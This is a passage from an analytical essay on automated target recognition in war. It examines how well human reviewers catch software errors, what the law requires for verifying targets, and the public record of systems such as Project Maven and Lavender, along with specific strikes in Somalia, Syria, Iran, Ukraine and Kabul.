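Horowitz and Kahn argued that a public sample was adequate because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. Their later study with Samotin weakens that argument, because cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for matched civilians, and followed wrong advice about half as often. Military training may explain the difference, but the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots were in common use. The cadets were also students taking an online survey, not experienced targeting staff.

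Professional experience does not always help. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to find a person in a list of similar faces that software had picked from a passport database. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and trained passport officers who used the system daily did no better. The task resembles reviewing disguised targets, because the software has already removed the easy cases and left the reviewer with look-alikes.

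Training therefore seems more likely to help when reviewers can learn reliable distinguishing features, as with aircraft. The mechanisms probably apply to trained crews too, but the percentages do not. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Real crews have more information and can consult colleagues, but they may also be exhausted, hurried or under orders. None of these experiments measured how often trained crews reject a recogniser's false alarms in scenes where an opponent has deliberately mixed protected people and objects with military ones.

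### What a reviewer can catch in a mixed scene

A reviewer needs the image, not just a label and coordinates, to catch a deceptive pattern. With the image, the reviewer can see, for example, that an object labelled as an armoured carrier is a school bus.

Human reviewers cannot catch a good disguise from the image alone. If an army learned that some ambulances were carrying ammunition and set its software to flag ambulances on a certain road, a reviewer could not tell from the images which flags were false. The reviewer would need to know where each vehicle had come from, or whether a local hospital expected it.

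When civilians are deliberately placed among military targets, the reviewer also has to weigh the harm to them against the value of the strike. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied how advice affects a similar judgement. After three months of working with a human or robot adviser, 62 US military cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians.

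About 48% of the cadets changed their answer, with almost no difference between human and robot advisers. When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. The study had no group without advice, so being asked repeatedly may explain some of the changes. Even so, a recommendation to strike could influence how reviewers weigh civilian lives, as well as whether they believe the label.

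### Whether a human check is enough

Human reviewers can bring in knowledge that no sensor has. A local officer may know that families have returned to a block of flats, or that farmers carry long tools at harvest. But people who fire weapons also misidentify targets. According to CNA (2018), a US research organisation, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

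CNA concludes that human judgement is most useful when applied throughout the targeting process, before the final decision to fire. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area before planning operations there. CNA found that this and related changes reduced civilian casualties without apparently making the missions less effective. Knowing what is normal also helps against mixing, because it could reveal an ambulance that never visits a hospital. An opponent who knows about the surveillance can send the ambulance to one, but that takes time and effort.

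Critics of relying on human review expect it to become a formality. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) describes a fighter pilot who receives a rapid list of targets from a drone and overlooks a civilian aircraft among them. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

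Arithmetic supports their concern. In an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has five minutes per flag if there are 96 flags, but only 30 seconds if there are 960. Thirty seconds may be long enough to see that an "armoured carrier" is a school bus, but not to check whether anyone lives in a building or trace where an ambulance came from. A high volume of flags therefore leaves no time for the checks that disguise and placement require, but reviewers can still do the simplest visual check, which makes the review look adequate.

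### What verification requires in law

Wolf argues that an attacker's duty to verify targets begins long before a reviewer sees a target flagged by software. The duty covers deciding which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, the choice of software, the features the software uses, and the classification itself. It also covers finding the right person or building afterwards. Wolf mentions the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, when the attackers mistook it for another building. A reviewer who confirmed only that the intended building was a lawful target would not have prevented this mistake.

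Wolf would first measure how often the software's flags are false, then consider that rate together with how often reviewers catch the false ones. If too many false flags get past the reviewers, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack. If the result is better but could still improve, an army must take each further precaution whose benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Halving the errors would spare 100 civilians in every 1,000 people flagged if one flag in five was false, but only five if one in 100 was. An improvement that brings a serious military disadvantage might therefore be compulsory for the first system but optional for the second.

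One such precaution is to give reviewers more time for each target, though the same staff can then process fewer targets. On Wolf's approach, an army can't reject this precaution just because it slows operations, but has to weigh the delay against the number of civilians the extra time would save. To do so, the army needs to measure how often reviewers catch false flags at different speeds, which it could do by slipping known false flags into their ordinary work during exercises.

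Wolf doubts that a reviewer can retrace how software combined many weak clues about a person, so he also considers giving the reviewer features that the software did not use. He takes an example from press reports about Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to propose members of armed groups in Gaza as targets. The reports, whose accuracy is disputed, say that operators checked only whether the proposed target was male. That check could catch a woman whom the software had flagged by mistake, but it could never catch a civilian man.

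## The record from recent wars

The accuracy of the Lavender reports is disputed, and most public information about recognition software in war has similar weaknesses. It comes from journalists, monitoring groups and occasional remarks by officials, and seldom from test data or strike logs.

The system with the longest public record is Project Maven, a US military programme that trains software to find people, vehicles and buildings in images and video from drones and satellites. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it. The name now covers both the detection models and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines many sources of data and lets staff plan strikes on one screen. A report that a strike "used Maven" may therefore mean that a model found the target, or only that somebody planned the strike with Palantir's program.

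### Project Maven's reported accuracy

In 2024, Bloomberg published the often-quoted figure of about 60% for Maven's accuracy. According to The Kyiv Independent's account of the Bloomberg figures, soldiers using various kinds of imagery correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow.

The soldiers' score provides a baseline, which most published figures for recognisers lack. But there is no matching score for soldiers in snow, so the comparison doesn't show whether the software's disadvantage grew there. The figures also cover only tanks and don't separate misses from false positives.

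Other accuracy figures for Maven's first models vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. But the journalist Katrina Manson writes in her 2026 book *Project Maven* that the first models' detection accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions was below 30% and at times below 10%.

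These claims may not conflict, since software usually does best on scenes like those it was trained on. They may also measure different things. If a model labels 10 of the 50 lorries in a video and gets eight right, 80% of its labels are correct, but it has correctly identified only 16% of the lorries. None of the published figures gives the share of civilian objects that Maven labels as military, with or without an opponent trying to raise it.

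### Somalia before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn* (November 2026), Shabibi examined whether civilian harm changed when the Maven software arrived. He wrote the analysis for Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, and published it jointly with The Intercept, an American news site. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars compared the strikes it had recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The table's counts come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The third row is deaths divided by strikes.

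| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher rate of deaths per strike. The software could have contributed to both increases. Maven's purposes include finding more targets and speeding up attacks, so its users would have wanted a rise in strikes.

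The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If "1 in 7" means nine of 64 strikes and "more than 1 in 5" means 31 of 153, a gap at least this wide would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the true share had not changed.

Bot Mutiny lists other changes, named in the article, that happened at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules were looser, officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

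The timing makes these causes hard to separate. According to coverage around The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), the rules were loosened in March 2017, so about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period fell under the looser rules. A monthly count could show whether strikes had already begun to rise in spring 2017. If they had, the software could not have started the rise, although it might still have added to it. The US military's annual totals are too coarse to show this. The military declared 19 air strikes in 2016, then counted 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, according to The Intercept (2020).

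A comparison with a war in which US forces adopted the looser rules without the software might also help. Iraq and Syria can't provide this comparison because, according to Manson, Maven arrived there in December 2017 too.

The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering the campaign since 2007, estimates 91–167 civilian deaths from incidents with reasonably good evidence, while US forces had confirmed five. The minimum figures in the November comparison add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the page's lower estimate for all 18 years, so the comparison must use broader criteria or newer records. The before-and-after ratio would not be distorted if the same criteria applied to both periods and local reporting was equally thorough, but reporting often improves once a campaign attracts attention.

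Civilians can die through human error even when such software is available, as one strike in the "after" period shows. On 1 April 2018, Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam got a lift in a pickup truck. An American task force watched live video of everyone who entered the truck and recorded each "adult male", but mistook the mother and child for a man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) published a Pentagon inquiry that acknowledged the strike killed a woman and child but found that the task force had followed standard procedures. Software is not known to have played a part in the misidentification, and there is no sign that anyone put the mother and child in the truck as shields.

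Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence the software reduced harm. Palantir told him that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply contains no figures. The Somali data can't rule out Palantir's claim, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died under the looser rules without Maven.

### Two strikes with a reported link to Maven

The clearest known case of a Maven detection leading to an attack on civilians happened in Syria in October 2019. While US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, three farm workers were driving home through the village of Barisha, about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters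 killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If the software reported only a vehicle, its label was correct. The men died because the commander judged the vehicle to be a threat, and public accounts don't include what he saw or believed at the time. Had the software missed the vehicle, as the human observers did, the men would probably have got home, even though a miss is usually counted as an error. Nobody had arranged for the men to be near the military operation, so this was not a case of deliberate mixing.

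The second link is weaker. In February 2024, US forces carried out 85 air strikes in one night against Iran-backed groups in Iraq and Syria. One of them, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had gone outside after hearing a noise in the sky. *Проект Maven*, an article on the Russian-language Latvian news site Press.lv, reports that a US military official said Maven helped select targets in the operation. The military acknowledged that the strike had probably killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. It later said it could not tell whether the system played a part in that strike. Al-Rawi died beside a vehicle that the missile destroyed, so the software, if the military used it, may have identified the vehicle correctly.

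### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for a death toll of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports more than 150 deaths, while Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports more than 175 students and staff killed.

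The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the people who compile target lists were to blame. They said that the base was probably on a list the US military had built up over decades, and that analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. According to Reuters, even Iranian business listings included the school. Livingstone notes that CNN also reported that outdated data led to the strike.

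People would normally have checked the target again in the day or two before the attack. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can search far more imagery and text than a team of analysts. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on this target list. The procedure his sources describe also has a gap, because the software looks for changes only after a person suspects one, and reviewers with old information had little reason to suspect anything.

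Other AI was in use during the campaign, which partly explains the early suspicion. The Maven Smart System uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Futurism cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US forces attacked more than 3,000 targets in Iran with the help of intelligence gathered by Claude. Summarising documents is a different task from recognising objects in images, and neither report shows that either kind of software chose the school. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth in March to ask how much the military had relied on AI in Iran. Albergotti's explanation rests on his sources, not on a published official finding.

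Minab is therefore not a proven failure of automated target recognition. It is also not a proven case of shielding, which requires the specific aim of preventing an attack. The wall separated the children from the base, and the published accounts give no evidence that Iran kept the school there to protect the base. The strike does show how dangerous it can be for a school to stand next to a base when the information about the target is years old. A military label that was correct for the whole compound in 2012 was wrong for one of its buildings by 2017, although that building may have looked much the same from above.

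### The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

The best evidence of civilian deaths caused by software choosing what to hit comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone dived towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* published an investigation in August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises in detail.

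Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told the newspaper that no person was steering the drone. They believe that it worked like this:

1. Before launch, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station.
2. The drone compared its camera's view with stored images of the terrain to stay on course.
3. Near the petrol station, its software looked for a kind of object it had learned to recognise, probably propane tanks, and chose one to attack.

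They had several reasons for believing this. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside drones of this type. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images and the code, which showed what kinds of targets the software had learned to recognise.

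The missing antennas alone would prove little because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without one could simply be following a programmed route. The code is much stronger evidence, but it comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that if the findings were confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI guidance. The Insider's headline, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), omits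 that condition.

Even if every finding is correct, this was probably not a false positive in the usual sense. Ukrainian services say that the drones' targets included petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. A petrol station in a city is normally civilian, though one that supplies an army can be a military objective. If the software was designed to detect propane tanks and did so, it worked as intended. People chose to send the drone to a petrol station and to make propane tanks a target class. Nobody is known to have mixed military and civilian objects at the site, and with a more accurate recogniser the drone might have hit the tanks instead of the wall and killed more people.

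Both sides have so far used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has already picked. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing fully autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is running its own tests in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and there are no reports of deaths from them. A drone that chooses its own target close to the front would meet deliberate concealment far more often than one sent to a petrol station. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that camouflage can defeat automatic targeting. He has practical experience but gave no error rates. Camouflage is also a lawful ruse that mostly causes misses, so we can infer little from it about how such drones would treat an ambulance or a disguised lorry.

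### Kabul and the misreading of ordinary conduct

The American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 often appears in arguments about targeting software, although the known errors were human. Islamic State had bombed the city's airport three days earlier, and US forces expected another attack. For about eight hours they followed a white Toyota driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation. They thought the water containers he loaded were explosives. The missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children. The US military first said it had stopped a car bomb, then admitted in September that all ten were civilians. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law.

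Just Security's suggestion that software contributed remains conjecture, and there was no mixing, since Ahmadi was taking water home.

The Kabul case still bears on target recognition because it shows a limit to watching for longer. The earlier arithmetic on repeated observations assumed that they were independent. In Kabul, the observers interpreted each of their many observations in light of their first suspicion, so the later ones made them more confident without providing much new evidence. A person reviewing a possible target flagged by a machine could make the same mistake.

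### Claims of shielding and disguise

Accounts of deliberate mixing are common in recent wars, as are denials. In Gaza, where Israel reportedly used Lavender, Israeli officials said that Hamas ran a command centre beneath al-Shifa, the territory's largest hospital. Hamas and hospital staff denied it. Israeli troops entered the hospital in November 2023 and later showed journalists weapons and a tunnel, but people still disagreed about whether these amounted to a command centre. Israel has been accused too. In 2025 the Associated Press reported accounts from Palestinians and Israeli soldiers that troops had forced Palestinians to enter buildings and tunnels ahead of them. The Israeli army said that it prohibits using civilians as shields and was investigating several cases.

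Amnesty International reported in August 2022 that Ukrainian forces had set up bases in schools and hospitals and fired from residential areas. President Zelensky accused the organisation of shifting blame from the aggressor to the victim. Amnesty's findings, even if accurate, do not establish shielding, since a unit may occupy an empty school for its cellar and thick walls.

These disputes are about purpose and use, which images alone cannot settle. A recogniser could correctly label al-Shifa a hospital without helping to establish what lay beneath it. Lavender reportedly rated people, not buildings, so even confirming a command centre there would not show how well Lavender performed when protected people were mixed with military ones.

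Disguise tests a recogniser more directly. The clearest recent example is the converted fishing boats that Reifschneider describes. The reports he collected concern the boats themselves, so to judge how well recognition worked, an investigator would also need the labels that a defending ship's software gave to those boats and to the genuine fishing boats around them.

### Gaps in the field record

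Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to learning from these wars. The number of US strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted is classified, and the Pentagon rarely discloses whether a particular strike involved AI. According to Shabibi's article, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Missing records may be a further obstacle. The military said it could not tell whether Maven had contributed to the Al-Qaim strike, and if armies do not record what the software did in each strike, releasing their files would not reveal its role.

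The record also omits correct refusals, where software recognised a civilian object as civilian and nobody attacked it. Suppose two armies each strike ten civilian lorries by mistake. The first army's software had examined 200 civilian lorries parked among military ones, an error rate of 5%, while the second's had examined 20,000, an error rate of 0.05%. A casualty monitor would record ten strikes for each army, although the second's error rate was a hundred times lower. Misses are just as hard to count. If a launcher in a market escapes notice, investigators have no crater to examine, and often nobody knows the software made an error.

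Investigators also concentrate on strikes that killed civilians, so the known cases are a poor sample of everything the software did. The strikes in Barisha and Zaporizhzhia became known because people died and journalists pursued the story. Armies have an incentive to publicise their successes, so combining their accounts with the investigators' cases would not produce an error rate.

Even a complete list of strikes would lack a comparison group. To learn whether recognition software reduces or increases civilian deaths, an investigator would need to compare similar attacks with and without it, under the same rules, in the same kind of place, and against opponents who mixed their forces with civilians to the same degree. Commanders don't assign software to strikes at random, and they may use it most in strikes on targets that move quickly or hide among civilians, which are also the strikes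 most likely to go wrong without it. The opponent may respond to the software by hiding more equipment among civilians, making it harder to identify. A rise in deaths could therefore reflect worse software, harder targets or a change in the opponent's behaviour, and casualty counts alone cannot separate the three.
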